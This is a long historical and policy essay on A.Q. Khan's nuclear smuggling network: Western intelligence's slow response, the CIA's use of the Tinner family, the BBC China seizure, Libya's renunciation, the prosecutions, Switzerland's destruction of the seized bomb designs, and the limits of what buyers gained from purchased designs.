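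By then the United States had decided that it needed Pakistan. It had cut off aid in 1979 because Pakistan was importing enrichment and reprocessing technology, but that December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. On 26 December the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote to President Carter that "our security policy toward Pakistan cannot be dictated by our nonproliferation policy". The Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?* quotes this memo and reports that the Reagan administration went on to secure $3.2 billion in economic and military aid for Pakistan, while Congress waived the nuclear sanctions for six years. In return, Pakistan channelled American support to the Afghan resistance.

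American officials knew a great deal about the trade they were overlooking. The National Security Agency routinely intercepted faxes and telexes from German and Swiss firms trading with Pakistan. Washington sent Turkey dozens of formal protests about shipments of electrical components, but it would not officially acknowledge Turkey's part in the trade, because doing so would have required it to cut off military aid to a NATO ally. In 1984 the US ambassador in Islamabad praised the CIA station chief's work on the Pakistani bomb and added that he would "sleep better if he and his people did not find out so much".

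In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which made aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying each year that the country had no nuclear weapon. Presidents kept certifying this until 1990, by which time the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. But Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, has said that Pakistan had the bomb by 1987. Many people who were in Congress at the time told Corera they felt the administration had lied to them.

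For most of the 1980s, the United States tolerated Khan's purchases for Pakistan, though it did not necessarily know about any sales. Senator John Glenn warned repeatedly that Pakistan's weapons technology would reach the Middle East, particularly Iran. His warnings had some basis, since intelligence reports had mentioned a nuclear cooperation agreement between Pakistan and Iran. The suppliers who would later serve Iran and Libya were already working for Khan, and governments could have put at least some of them out of business while they had only one customer. The Arms Control Association found little evidence that anyone shut down a single supplier, even after American aid to Pakistan stopped in 1990.

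### Losing track of the sales

The United States had more freedom to act against Khan in the 1990s, but it paid less attention to him as his sales grew. No government stopped the deliveries to Iran in the mid-1990s or to Libya in 1997.

There had been clues, including General Beg's reported threat to American officials and the Iraqi memo from Hussein Kamel's farm. During the decade, British intelligence also picked up occasional signs that Khan was discussing sales abroad, but it did not yet see them as parts of one business.

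James Lawler, who led CIA operations against the network, has admitted that "we were very slow". In The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan's nuclear network*, he says the agency took Khan's work for Pakistan seriously but did not imagine that he would start supplying others. Pakistan's need for parts already seemed to explain why any European company would do business with Khan. A crate sent from Switzerland to Dubai would have looked much the same whether the final customer was in Pakistan or Iran.

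Corera thinks European governments deserve more blame than they usually get, because most of the businessmen were European and well known to their own authorities. One of them told Corera he knew that every deal he did with Khan was being watched. If so, somebody was collecting information on the deals without asking why Khan was buying so much.

American analysts also had a low opinion of the customers. Before 1999 they generally saw Libya as an "inept bungler" that lacked the industry and trained scientists for a weapons programme, according to *Case Study*, the chapter on Libya in the 2005 report of a US presidential commission on intelligence. Libya's unopened crates later showed that they were largely right about its abilities. But their scepticism gave them little reason to look for a seller offering to make up for what Libya lacked.

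### Getting inside

Lawler returned to CIA headquarters in 1994 from a posting in an Alpine country, and his new job was to disrupt the trade in nuclear equipment. He concluded that to defeat proliferation and proliferators, he needed to "become a proliferator" himself. He took this method from the "Trust", a fake opposition group that the Soviet secret police ran in the 1920s to draw in their real enemies.

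The CIA therefore set up companies abroad that appeared to sell nuclear-related components. These companies supplied deliberately faulty goods to slow down or damage the programmes that bought them. They could also have learned a good deal from inquiries that never led to an order, since each would show what the customer still lacked. Lawler says that at most ten people at headquarters worked on the operation full-time, with help from officers overseas.

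The Intelligence Studies Project at the University of Texas confirms that Lawler headed the CIA's team against Khan and received an agency award for that work. But he is describing his own operation two decades later, and he is unreliable on some details. For example, he says the *BBC China* was carrying "hundreds of thousands" of nuclear components, about ten times as many as the Malaysian police listed.

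American and British intelligence on the network became much clearer around 2000. American agencies learned that year that the network's centrifuge shipments were going to Libya. In April Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for ministers, linked Khan to enrichment equipment for a Middle Eastern customer that it thought was Libya. By September it was reporting that the network was preparing to mass-produce parts for large centrifuge plants. American intelligence also discovered, through what the CIA's director, George Tenet, called "operational daring", that Libya had got a nuclear weapon design from the network. The commission does not give a date for this discovery.

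People often credit these successes to the Tinners, the Swiss family that supervised much of the manufacturing. According to Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N-supplies, says NYT*, the New York Times reported in 2008 that the CIA had recruited Urs Tinner in 2000, and that he later persuaded his father Friedrich and brother Marco to join. The family reportedly received $10 million over four years and helped the CIA pass sabotaged equipment to Libya and Iran.

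The Tinners told a different story at their 2012 trial in Switzerland. Albright and Rietz report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that Friedrich testified he had made the first contact with the CIA himself and brought in his sons later. On 18 June 2003, the family signed a $1 million contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company. They also received a daily rate, and the CIA bought goods they had made for Khan's network but could no longer sell. All three admitted that they had knowingly helped Libya's weapons programme until June 2003.

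ISIS cites Swiss prosecutors who also date Urs's formal relationship with the CIA to 2003, though he may have been a reluctant source before then. It adds that he was complaining about substandard aluminium in March 2002. This suggests that he wasn't trying to sabotage centrifuges at the time, but it doesn't prove it, because an informer who tolerated bad metal might have lost his job. The contract is the firmest evidence, and the agencies' knowledge in 2000 probably came mostly from other sources. ISIS's *A Note on Eli Lake's New Report "Operation Sabotage"* says the Tinners were important to the operation but people have often exaggerated their role.

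The disagreement over dates affects how we judge what the family did. If Urs was working for the CIA from 2000, the agency let its own agent help equip Libya while he set up the production line at SCOPE, the Malaysian factory. If he began in 2003, he spent most of that time working only for Khan. The Swiss judges thought the Tinners had cooperated mainly because they feared the consequences of refusing and needed money while Tahir was slow to pay them. Albright said more bluntly in Swissinfo's *Lessons not yet learned in Tinner nuclear case* that "they only stopped because they got caught".

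Some of the sabotage stories are also hard to verify. The German magazine Focus reported in 2005 that seven vacuum pumps sold to American national laboratories in 2000 had ended up in Iran and Libya. One reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz through a trading company in Dubai. ISIS does not know whether the Tinners had anything to do with the pumps.

### What the inspectors found at Natanz

The network's exposure began in Iran, with no visible help from the agents inside the network. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. IAEA inspectors gained access the following February. Corera describes them walking past a single centrifuge in a glass case and into a hall where a cascade was already standing. Nearby was a much larger hall with room for about 50,000 centrifuges.

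Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, asked his Iranian escort how Iran had managed to build the centrifuges. The escort said they had used information from the internet. But Trevor Edwards, a British inspector who had worked at Urenco in the early 1970s, recognised the machines. They matched the models he remembered, down to the dimensions of individual parts, and he knew that Khan had been at Urenco at the same time.

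Inspectors could not tell from the centrifuges alone who had delivered them or when, and a memory of events thirty years earlier would not be enough to convict anyone. But the IAEA had found the machines openly and could publish what it learned, whereas the CIA and MI6 could not quote their informers. Iran now had to account for equipment it had denied having. When it blamed imported parts for the traces of enriched uranium, it led the IAEA to its suppliers.

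### Five containers at Taranto

The *BBC China* left Dubai in the autumn of 2003 with a cargo for Libya. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Tenet and another senior CIA officer, Stephen Kappes, briefed President Bush and Vice President Cheney about the shipment in advance. Bush and Cheney reportedly approved a "double play", in which the shipment would be seized as Urs Tinner slipped out of Malaysia with the factory's hard disk and his personnel file. Lewis, in Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006), finds this believable but complains that Suskind cites hardly any sources. The German magazine Der Spiegel dated Tinner's departure to November, after the seizure, so the two events may not have coincided. Dawn reported in 2009 that Tinner had told Swiss television he tipped off American intelligence about the delivery.

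The ship had already passed through the Suez Canal when it made an unscheduled stop at Taranto on 4 October. According to one account, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), published by the British defence research institute RUSI, recounts that American military trucks then took five of them to a guarded warehouse. The officials evidently had excellent information about SCOPE's shipment but knew less about the Turkish components, which stayed on board.

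The governments kept the seizure secret for some time. Tenet later wrote that they were pleased with it but "reluctant to make too big a deal of it". American and British officials could show the crates to Libya, Pakistan or Malaysia as evidence without explaining how they had known which ship to stop. Intelligence reports, by contrast, usually persuade only people who trust whoever wrote them, and may reveal who supplied the information. The officials took the evidence to the Malaysian authorities in November, which led to the police investigation of Tahir and SCOPE.

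### Libya gives up its programme

Libyan envoys had approached Britain and the United States in March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq. Officials from the three countries then met secretly in London over several months, according to The Washington Times (2004), and a team of CIA and MI6 officers inspected Libyan sites that autumn and again in December. Corera describes deep suspicion on both sides, with the British and Americans thinking the Libyans were hiding things and the Libyans fearing that a full confession would be used to justify invading them. The officers also had to get the Libyans talking without alerting Khan's partners.

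Lawler says the room went silent when negotiators presented the Libyans with the evidence from the ship. The Libyans then admitted that they had a nuclear programme. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

American officials have offered several explanations for the decision. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, said in 2004 that Bush had made Muammar Gaddafi realise how dangerous his position was. The US commission calls the intelligence operations that led to the seizure a "critical factor", but it also suggests that Gaddafi may have been discouraged by how little progress his scientists had made. He had been trying to end Libya's isolation since the late 1990s, largely because he wanted Western investment. Before the programme became known, CIA political analysts had suggested that renouncing such weapons would be a natural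 next step for him.

The seizure at Taranto probably determined how much Libya confessed, but it did not prompt the talks, which had begun about six months earlier. Gaddafi may have hoped to restore relations with the West while secretly keeping his centrifuges, and after the seizure he had good reason to think the West would know about them. The invasion of Iraq probably hurried him, but he had begun seeking reconciliation years earlier.

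Libya's decision did more than anything else to expose the network, because Libya was now willing to hand over what it had bought. Inspectors obtained machines, drawings, the weapon design and the names of suppliers. They could also compare Libya's purchases with Iran's, and the IAEA's experts concluded that the two countries' P-2 drawings had the same origin. In January 2004 American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment from Libya to Tennessee.

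### Pressure on Musharraf

Khan was still living in Pakistan as a national hero. The government's one known attempt to catch him in the act, the search of a chartered aircraft in 2000, had found nothing. Someone had probably warned him, so anything the CIA or MI6 shared with Pakistan might also have reached him. After September 2001 the United States again needed Pakistan as an ally, this time against al-Qaeda, and was reluctant to embarrass Pakistan's president.

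Tenet raised the subject with Musharraf in a New York hotel room in September 2003, shortly before the seizure at Taranto. In Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025), Lawler says Tenet brought "absolutely incontrovertible evidence" and told Musharraf that Khan was betraying Pakistan's secrets to "at least the Libyans and maybe others". According to Lawler, Musharraf replied that he was going to kill Khan. His anger may have been real, but he can't have been completely surprised, because he had questioned Khan about North Korea in 1999 and removed him from KRL in 2001.

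The meeting did not immediately end Khan's career. Pakistani investigators questioned him that autumn, but Musharraf did not want to put him on trial. Then Libya began handing over its records, and the affair could not stay secret much longer. At the end of January 2004, US Secretary of State Colin Powell telephoned Musharraf, a call that Corera treats as the end of Khan's career.

On 1 February General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, told 20 Pakistani journalists that Khan had signed a 12-page confession admitting that he had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Three of those journalists, cited by the Arms Control Association, said Khan was defending himself by claiming that General Beg had approved the help to Iran and that two other former army chiefs had supported the deal with North Korea.

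Khan left all of this out of his televised speech on 4 February, in which he offered his "deepest regrets and unqualified apologies to a traumatised nation" and took all the responsibility. The contrast suggests that he gave up his accusations as part of the agreement that brought him a pardon. Corera reports that Khan had smuggled information out of the country as insurance, which would have given the government a reason to bargain too. Pakistan then refused to let foreigners question him, so the CIA and the IAEA had to send their questions through Pakistani intelligence.

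The Bush administration accepted this arrangement. The Arms Control Association saw it as a repeat of the 1980s, with the war on terrorism in place of the Cold War. Musharraf had helped against the Taliban, and the United States had lifted its nuclear sanctions and promised billions of dollars in aid. The comparison is fair for Khan's interrogation, but in the 1980s Washington had also let his business continue.

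### Was it right to wait?

Collins and Frantz argue that the CIA should have acted much earlier. The presenter of the American radio programme Fresh Air summarised their view by saying the agency was "addicted to information, not action". They praise it for recruiting sources inside the network but accuse it of then watching while Khan went on selling. In WHYY's *Peddling armageddon*, Frantz says this lasted four years. The CIA's spokesman, quoted in SpaceWar's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs*, called the result a "very significant intelligence success".

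The table compares what British and American agencies knew with what the network was doing for Libya at the time.

| Year | What the agencies knew | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Khan ran an international network, was supplying Libya and was preparing for mass production | Delivered two sample L-2 centrifuges and two small cylinders of UF6 |
| 2001 | Libya might be able to build a weapon by 2007 | Delivered a large cylinder of UF6 and a workshop for making parts |
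| 2002 | Khan was working through Dubai, had a factory in Malaysia and was central to Libya's programme | Had delivered a bomb design by early in the year; began sending L-2 parts in bulk in December |
| 2003 | Libya's progress was becoming a serious concern | Continued to ship parts until the seizure in October |

British officials delayed action during these years because they wanted to learn how far the network extended and what other countries had bought. Closing one workshop would also have left the others running. Corera says that British and American officials considered blowing up some of the plants in Malaysia but ruled it out. They also wondered how to convince other governments that the intelligence was sound. Malaysian experts could not identify the centrifuge parts even after the seizure, so a warning without physical evidence might have achieved little.

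Collins and Frantz suspect the CIA of a less respectable motive, which was to stay in charge. According to an Arms Control Association review of their book *Fallout*, they argue that the agency always asked for more evidence and more time because other departments would take over once governments moved from spying to arrests or diplomacy. This may well have influenced some people at the CIA, but it does not explain why the British, who were not defending the CIA's position in Washington, also decided to wait.

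By delaying action, the agencies took a bigger risk than their success suggests. American analysts warned in December 2001 that Libya could have a nuclear weapon as early as 2007 if it received foreign help, eight years sooner than they had estimated in 1999. Anyone who believed this had reason to worry about each new shipment. The forecast was wrong because the analysts had assumed that if Libya could buy the parts, it could assemble them. Libya was far from having a bomb, so the delay did less harm than the agencies had reason to expect.

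Most of what Libya received could be taken away, and its centrifuges, cylinders and crates of parts ended up in American or international hands. But Libya had also received the bomb design, and nobody could be sure there were no other copies. According to Corera, Khan's partners began putting centrifuge designs on CDs in Dubai in 2002. If the police had arrested them in 2001, those discs might never have existed. The risk of designs being copied is a stronger argument for acting early than the centrifuge shipments, but the agencies do not seem to have given it much weight.

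Ending the wait earlier would have made little difference to Iran or North Korea, because their centrifuges had probably arrived before anyone could have used the new intelligence. Governments would have had to act in the 1980s or early 1990s to stop those sales. The Christian Science Monitor quotes Collins and Frantz as saying that the CIA could have stopped Khan before he began to help Pakistan build its arsenal, and reports that as early as 1978 the agency discussed assassinating him. That judgment relies on hindsight, since nobody knew in 1978 that he would sell to others. The inaction is harder to excuse by the late 1980s, when Glenn was publicly warning about Iran and the suppliers' names were on file.

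The decision to wait after 2000 looks defensible at first but more doubtful with each year. By March 2002 the JIC had identified Khan's base in Dubai, his main associates and the production in Malaysia, but the first major seizure came 19 months later. Some of that time went into collecting proof, and some passed while Washington and London prepared for war in Iraq.

Even after the long wait, intelligence agencies did not know everything. Tradefin's piping stayed in its South African factory for almost a year after the seizure. The Tinners apparently never told the CIA that they had nuclear weapon designs, according to an ISIS report of June 2008. Towards the end, agencies listening to Khan's partners heard them say that he had found another customer. In 2006 the agencies were still not sure who it was.

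## Punishments, and the digital designs that could not be recalled

Few of the people who ran the network spent long in prison, and Khan never stood trial for the sales. After his pardon in February 2004, he lived under house arrest in Islamabad for five years. No outside investigator interviewed him. Breivik and Toft report that some of the IAEA's written questions apparently went unanswered and that there were doubts about whether the answers it received were authentic or complete.

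Khan also kept his wealth. He owned a villa on Iran's Caspian coast, several luxury estates in Pakistan, and the hotel in Mali. In October 2006 his daughter Dina said that relatives abroad had his written account of events and would reveal it only if someone killed him or he disappeared.

In February 2009 the Islamabad High Court declared Khan a free citizen. The authorities continued to control his movements, officially for his own security, and he was still challenging the restrictions in court years later. He died in Islamabad on 10 October 2021, aged 85, after falling ill with Covid-19, and Pakistan gave him a state funeral.

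Pakistan did not prosecute Khan's colleagues either. Investigators questioned between 11 and 25 KRL employees and held most of them for some weeks. In May 2006 the Foreign Ministry said that Pakistan had investigated thoroughly and shared its conclusions with the IAEA and the countries concerned. The army had little reason to want a public trial, which would have raised the question of who had approved the flights and the cargo.

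### The trials abroad

By early 2007, when Breivik and Toft published their survey, prosecutors in eight countries had charged about fifteen people. Sentences ranged from fines to just over seven years in prison. The longest went to Rainer Vollmerich, a German middleman who had falsified end-user papers for goods he sent to Pakistan through South Africa. Most of the important Libya cases ended later.

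| Person | Country | Charge | Outcome and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Helping to build a centrifuge plant for Libya | Conviction in October 2008 under a plea deal; five and a half years |
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | Assisting the manufacture of nuclear weapons | Conviction in September 2012 under a plea deal; 50 months |
| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | The same, and forging documents | Conviction in September 2012 under a plea deal; 41 months |
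| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Assisting the manufacture of nuclear weapons | Conviction in September 2012 under a plea deal; 24 months, suspended |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | Offences connected with the piping system for Libya | Guilty plea in 2007; 18 years, suspended, with three years of supervision |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Offences connected with the piping system for Libya | Guilty plea in 2008; 13 years, suspended |
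| Johan Meyer | South Africa | Making centrifuge equipment for Libya | Release after six days; prosecutors dropped all charges, apparently in return for evidence |
| Henk Slebos | Netherlands | Exporting dual-use goods to Pakistan | Conviction in December 2005; four months and a large fine, which he appealed |
| Buhary Syed Abu Tahir | Malaysia | None | Detention without trial from 2004 to 2008 |

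The table's entry for Tahir differs from the 2007 survey by Breivik and Toft, who believed he had been free in Dubai since 2005. They also wrote that German police had arrested Friedrich Tinner in October 2004, but the Swiss court records show that the police arrested his son Urs.

British investigators dropped their inquiry into Griffin and his son, and Griffin won damages from a London newspaper that had said a Malaysian inquiry found him guilty. In Japan, four Mitutoyo executives pleaded guilty to illegal exports in December 2006. Jireh, one of the two Turkish suppliers, died before anyone investigated him.

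Earlier convictions suggest that light sentences did not deter people in this trade. A Dutch court convicted Slebos, a friend of Khan's from Delft, in 1983 for sending an American oscilloscope to Pakistan. In the 1990s his companies sent Pakistan about one shipment a week, and he ignored several official warnings. In 1998 a German court sentenced Ernst Piffl to almost four years for exporting centrifuge parts to Pakistan. At the end of his trial Piffl let slip that he had been helping German intelligence, yet Khan kept ordering from his firm until 2001. Khan may not have known, or he may have decided that a reliable supplier was worth the risk.

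### Why the cases were hard to prove

Most of these transactions crossed several borders, so prosecutors needed evidence from other governments. Germany asked Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Malaysia and South Africa for help with the case against Lerch, but by 2007 none had answered. His first trial also collapsed over procedural mistakes. The United States and the IAEA ran separate investigations and reportedly shared little information, because American officials thought the agency leaked.

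The Swiss case is the best documented. According to the Swiss Federal Criminal Court's judgment on the Tinners, *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012), Swiss authorities sent 22 requests for legal assistance to 17 countries, obtained documents and interviewed witnesses abroad. But Breivik and Toft report that Switzerland's appeals to the United States, which knew more about the family than anyone else did, had not succeeded by 2007.

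Prosecutors also had to show that the Tinners knew what they were building. Centrifuges can make reactor fuel as well as bomb material. The family, who worked for Khan and Tahir, said they had not known that Libya was the customer. Minutes of an October 1998 meeting mention buying equipment that could make all the parts for "2000 machines" a year. Friedrich admitted that the machines were "probably" centrifuges but said he had assumed they were for Pakistan. He also admitted that he knew from Pakistan's nuclear tests that May that Khan's assurances of peaceful use were false. The judges thought this was enough to show intent, whichever country was buying.

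The family's work for the CIA complicated the case further. In August 2007 the Swiss government refused to let prosecutors charge the Tinners, or the Americans they had dealt with, with espionage offences. It later removed the documents about this cooperation from the case. The judges therefore could not tell whether the Tinners had helped to expose or sabotage Libya's programme, and called the government's action hard to understand. Prosecutors gave the family the benefit of the doubt by charging them only for what they did before 18 June 2003, the date of their CIA contract. The court refused to reduce their sentences for helping the Americans because it did not regard the help as selfless and thought that giving it was an offence under Swiss law.

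At the hearing, prosecutors admitted that they would have had considerable difficulty proving their case in a full trial, partly because the time limit for some of the charges was running out. The judges thought Urs and Marco deserved about five years each and Friedrich considerably more. They accepted the lower sentences because they thought an acquittal would do nothing to discourage proliferation. Urs had spent about 50 months in custody and Marco about 41, so the plea deal gave them almost exactly the time they had already served. Friedrich's 24 months was the longest sentence that Swiss law allowed a court to suspend in full.

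Accounts belonging to the Tinners and their companies received 22.5 million francs from Tahir's orders between 1996 and October 2002. Much of this must have paid for machines and materials, and the court could not establish how the family divided the rest. The plea deal included penalties of 70,200 francs for Friedrich and 10,770 francs for Marco.

### How the designs became files

The charges against the Tinners included redrawing P-1 and P-2 parts from Khan's blueprints. Tahir told investigators that Urs had also digitised centrifuge drawings for Khan and that the network had given the Libyans one set of discs or similar storage media. Urs said he had copied some documents he was scanning and asked his father's opinion of them. Marco's computer held a diagram that Friedrich had digitised in December 2000, showing 5,832 centrifuges linked to enrich uranium to 90%.

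The network had good commercial reasons to digitize its designs. Unlike the poor paper drawings that had caused trouble in South Africa, a clean digital drawing could be sent to any number of workshops and corrected without starting again. The copies made the Libyan order easier to manage, but anyone who received one could keep it.

In its 2008 report on Libya, the IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including nuclear weapon designs, existed in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination". Some members of the network had documents on turning highly enriched uranium back into metal, casting and machining it, and testing weapon components. These were more up to date than the 15-page document on uranium metal that inspectors had found in Iran.

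American and UN officials had already confirmed that computers belonging to Swiss businessmen contained blueprints for at least two types of nuclear weapon, according to Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade*. The businessmen were the Tinners. The Libyans had received an older design on paper, in the tailor's shopping bags.

It is less clear how widely the weapon files had spread. Arab News reports that an unnamed senior diplomat told the Associated Press that the IAEA had known since 2005 that the network was peddling a sophisticated weapon design electronically. The Jerusalem Post went further and wrote that the network had passed much of its sensitive information to customers electronically. The IAEA itself says only that members of the network had the files, not that they sold them. Tahir's account of the discs for Libya is good evidence that the network distributed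 centrifuge drawings digitally, but the public evidence that it sold a digital bomb design is much weaker.

### What the Swiss government destroyed

Swiss police began searching the Tinners' homes and companies in November 2004 and seized a large amount of electronic data. In July 2006 the US attorney general told the Swiss justice minister that the data included bomb plans, which the justice ministry had not known. On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet ordered that everything seized from the family be destroyed. The federal police destroyed the material under IAEA supervision, finishing in June 2008.

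The interior minister, Pascal Couchepin, confirmed this publicly in May 2008. Swissinfo reported him as saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep the plans, given the risk that they could reach terrorists or an unauthorised state. Hirter's chronicle of Swiss politics records a different explanation circulating at the time, that the CIA had demanded the destruction to protect its informants.

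The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation der Eidgenössischen Räte, a parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, investigated the decision and published its findings in *Fall Tinner* (2009). It found that the cabinet first considered the risk from the plans sixteen months after the ministry learned of them. At that point there was no specific threat, and officials could still have improved the plans' security. The United States had suggested giving the plans to a state that could lawfully possess nuclear weapons, with Swiss prosecutors keeping access to them, but the cabinet never discussed this offer. The committee concluded that destroying everything was disproportionate.

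The American offer is some evidence against the theory that Washington only wanted to hide the CIA's role, at least for the bomb plans. But the danger from those plans cannot explain why the cabinet also destroyed ordinary business records. The committee's explanation was that nobody had separated the dangerous papers from the rest in time. The government was probably worried about the plans and also glad to be rid of a case that embarrassed it and an ally.

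### The copies in the archive

On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor in charge of the case found another set of the papers in his own office's archive. The committee explains how they got there in its section of the *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), the annual report of the oversight committees (Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen und Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation der eidgenössischen Räte). In 2006 the federal police copied their final report on the Tinners, with 39 folders of attachments, for their own use and offered the prosecutors' office a set too. Administrative staff accepted because it would save them photocopying, then put the folders in the archive because they were short of space. The prosecutor did not know about any of this.

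The project team that carried out the cabinet's order had spent weeks collecting Tinner papers from federal offices but missed this set. It also missed copies that had gone to two federal courts with the family's appeals. In April 2009 one of the courts wrote to the justice ministry to ask whether its papers needed special protection. The ministry later said the letter had never arrived.

An IAEA expert sorted the 39 folders over three days in March 2009. They contained 103 pages of nuclear weapon plans, or 58 after officials removed the duplicates. The justice ministry warned in its press release, *Fall Tinner* (EJPD, 2009), that someone who obtained these pages could use them to build nuclear weapons. The IAEA expert told the committee's president that the pages did not contain all the knowledge needed to build one. The ministry was defending a decision to destroy the pages and had reason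 to stress the danger, so the expert's judgment is probably the better guide. But even an incomplete design could save a weapons programme a good deal of work.

The IAEA also undermined the ministry's legal argument. In June 2009 it told the Swiss that a state without nuclear weapons should not, in principle, possess weapon documents, but that its purpose in obtaining them mattered. It added that destroying them would be safest once a trial was over. International law did not prohibit Switzerland from having documents about enrichment. Swiss law also allowed private people to have them, and required a permit only for taking such designs across the border. The committee pointed out that, absurdly, the cabinet was withholding from an investigating magistrate papers that any Swiss company could legally have possessed.

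The dispute escalated in July 2009, when the magistrate searched the federal police offices with the help of the Bern cantonal police. He seized a safe that he thought contained the keys to the files, but did not get the files. The cabinet eventually agreed to keep the copies until the case was over, although the court saw only descriptions in place of the bomb plans. The court notified the ministry in February 2013 that the judgments were final, according to TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*. The ministry then destroyed the copies while IAEA officials watched, and gave the agency a few enrichment documents it had requested, Swissinfo reports.

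### Why nobody could certify that the designs were gone

The Swiss missed 39 folders of paper when they tried to find every copy, even though conditions were unusually good. They were searching their own government's offices with a cabinet order and a dedicated team, and nobody is known to have been hiding anything from them.

Investigators had much less control over the copies outside Switzerland. Khan's partners had put designs on discs in Dubai, Libya had received at least one set, and Urs had made copies on his own initiative. Inspectors could compare Libya's crates of centrifuge parts with orders and shipping papers to estimate what was missing, but they had no comparable record of how many times a drawing had been copied. Witnesses could describe the copies they remembered making but could not rule out others, and most had good reason to conceal any they had kept.

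Switzerland's destruction of the files probably made the search harder. Computer files often record who created them and when, and investigators had used such traces to link particular files to Friedrich and Marco. The government destroyed the seized computers and discs and the investigators' duplicates, so nobody can now examine them for signs of further copying. The IAEA had seen some of the material, but the Swiss court could not go back to the originals. Destroying the files avoided a small risk of another leak but removed some of the best evidence about leaks that might already have happened.

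No public evidence shows that another government or a terrorist group obtained the digital bomb designs. That is only mildly reassuring, because a buyer could keep such a file for years without doing anything inspectors would notice.

### The rules that followed

On 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member to ban "non-state actors", meaning people and groups acting without a state's lawful authority, from acquiring, making or transferring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments must also secure related materials and control their export. Treaties had mostly dealt with what governments did, and the resolution addressed the gap this left. Malaysian law had such a gap, which had left SCOPE free to make centrifuge parts.

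Several of the countries that the network used did change their laws. Pakistan passed an export-control act in September 2004, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. The resolution probably contributed, as did embarrassment over Khan and pressure from Washington, but their effects are hard to separate. A Security Council committee collects governments' progress reports but cannot punish those that do little. The network's dealings in South Africa and Turkey had also shown that rules do little if nobody enforces them.

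Governments also tried to stop more shipments in transit. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, five months before the search of the *BBC China*. More than 100 states have since endorsed it, agreeing to use their existing powers to search suspicious ships and aircraft, share information and hold joint exercises. Boarding a foreign ship on the high seas still normally requires permission from the country where the ship is registered, so the United States has signed boarding agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries that register many of the world's merchant ships.

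American officials often presented the *BBC China* operation as the initiative's first great success. Others who knew about the operation said it was a separate effort. It could have gone ahead without the initiative, since the ship's German owners cooperated and the search took place in an Italian port. Most later seizures remain secret, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of illegal shipments governments stop.

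Resolution 1540 also covers technology, which includes designs, and many countries require a licence to send controlled drawings abroad electronically. Enforcing these rules is much harder than inspecting cargo. The network's piping system filled eleven shipping containers, but much of the weapon and centrifuge information that Libya received fitted on a single disc, according to Breivik and Toft.

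## How far the purchases advanced the buyers' programmes

The network never gave a customer a working enrichment plant. Libya received crates of parts but no rotors for its main order, Iran received drawings and poor components, and North Korea received perhaps two dozen machines. Iran and North Korea nevertheless later built plants with thousands of centrifuges. RUSI calls Khan's contribution to their success "hotly debated", and how much he contributed depends partly on what a buyer has to supply for itself.

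### Why a drawing is not enough

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and do not get from documents or machines. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone could explain in writing. MacKenzie, a sociologist, wrote the book's chapter on nuclear weapons with Graham Spinardi. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories and studied how other countries fared when they tried to copy an existing bomb.

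An American official remarked that having a bomb design does not mean being able to build the bomb on the first try. The Soviet Union had the best instructions, a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for it at Los Alamos. Soviet scientists decided to copy the bomb but still needed four years, slightly longer than the original American project, and had to repeat the same calculations and experiments. Britain took five years, although it had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. Pakistan reportedly spent several years learning to make the explosive system work, even with its Chinese bomb design.

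These cases all concern building bombs rather than centrifuges. The times are hard to interpret, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, because each country was producing its own plutonium or HEU while it worked on the weapon. Their account of Iraq, however, also covers enrichment. Iraq bought a great deal of specialised equipment from Western companies in the years before the 1991 war and searched the published literature thoroughly, but a shortage of skilled people still delayed both its enrichment work and its weapon design.

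*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes the best-known centrifuge example, in which many Iranian machines went out of balance and, in the words of the country's atomic energy chief, "turned to powder". Engineers eventually discovered that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving enough sweat and skin to unbalance a rotor. Iran probably also lost some weeks of work.

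Iran was missing a simple instruction, to wear gloves, which its suppliers had left out or perhaps thought too obvious to mention. Carrigan treats this as a case of tacit knowledge, but a seller can supply such an instruction with a telephone call or a better manual. A feel for when a machine is about to fail is much harder to pass on. Albright and Hinderstein think the key to the network's success was its "virtual library" of designs and detailed manufacturing manuals, which could contain many of the lessons that Kahuta's engineers had learned by breaking centrifuges.

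To use what it has bought, a buyer also needs engineers, machine shops, and managers who can keep them working together for years, often in secret. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists physicists, uranium, and institutions that can manage a large construction project among the requirements for a bomb. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost always relied on their own scientists, many of them trained abroad, and almost never recruited foreigners for significant parts of the work. South Africa, for example, sent five future laboratory heads to train at Argonne, an American national laboratory.

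### Libya

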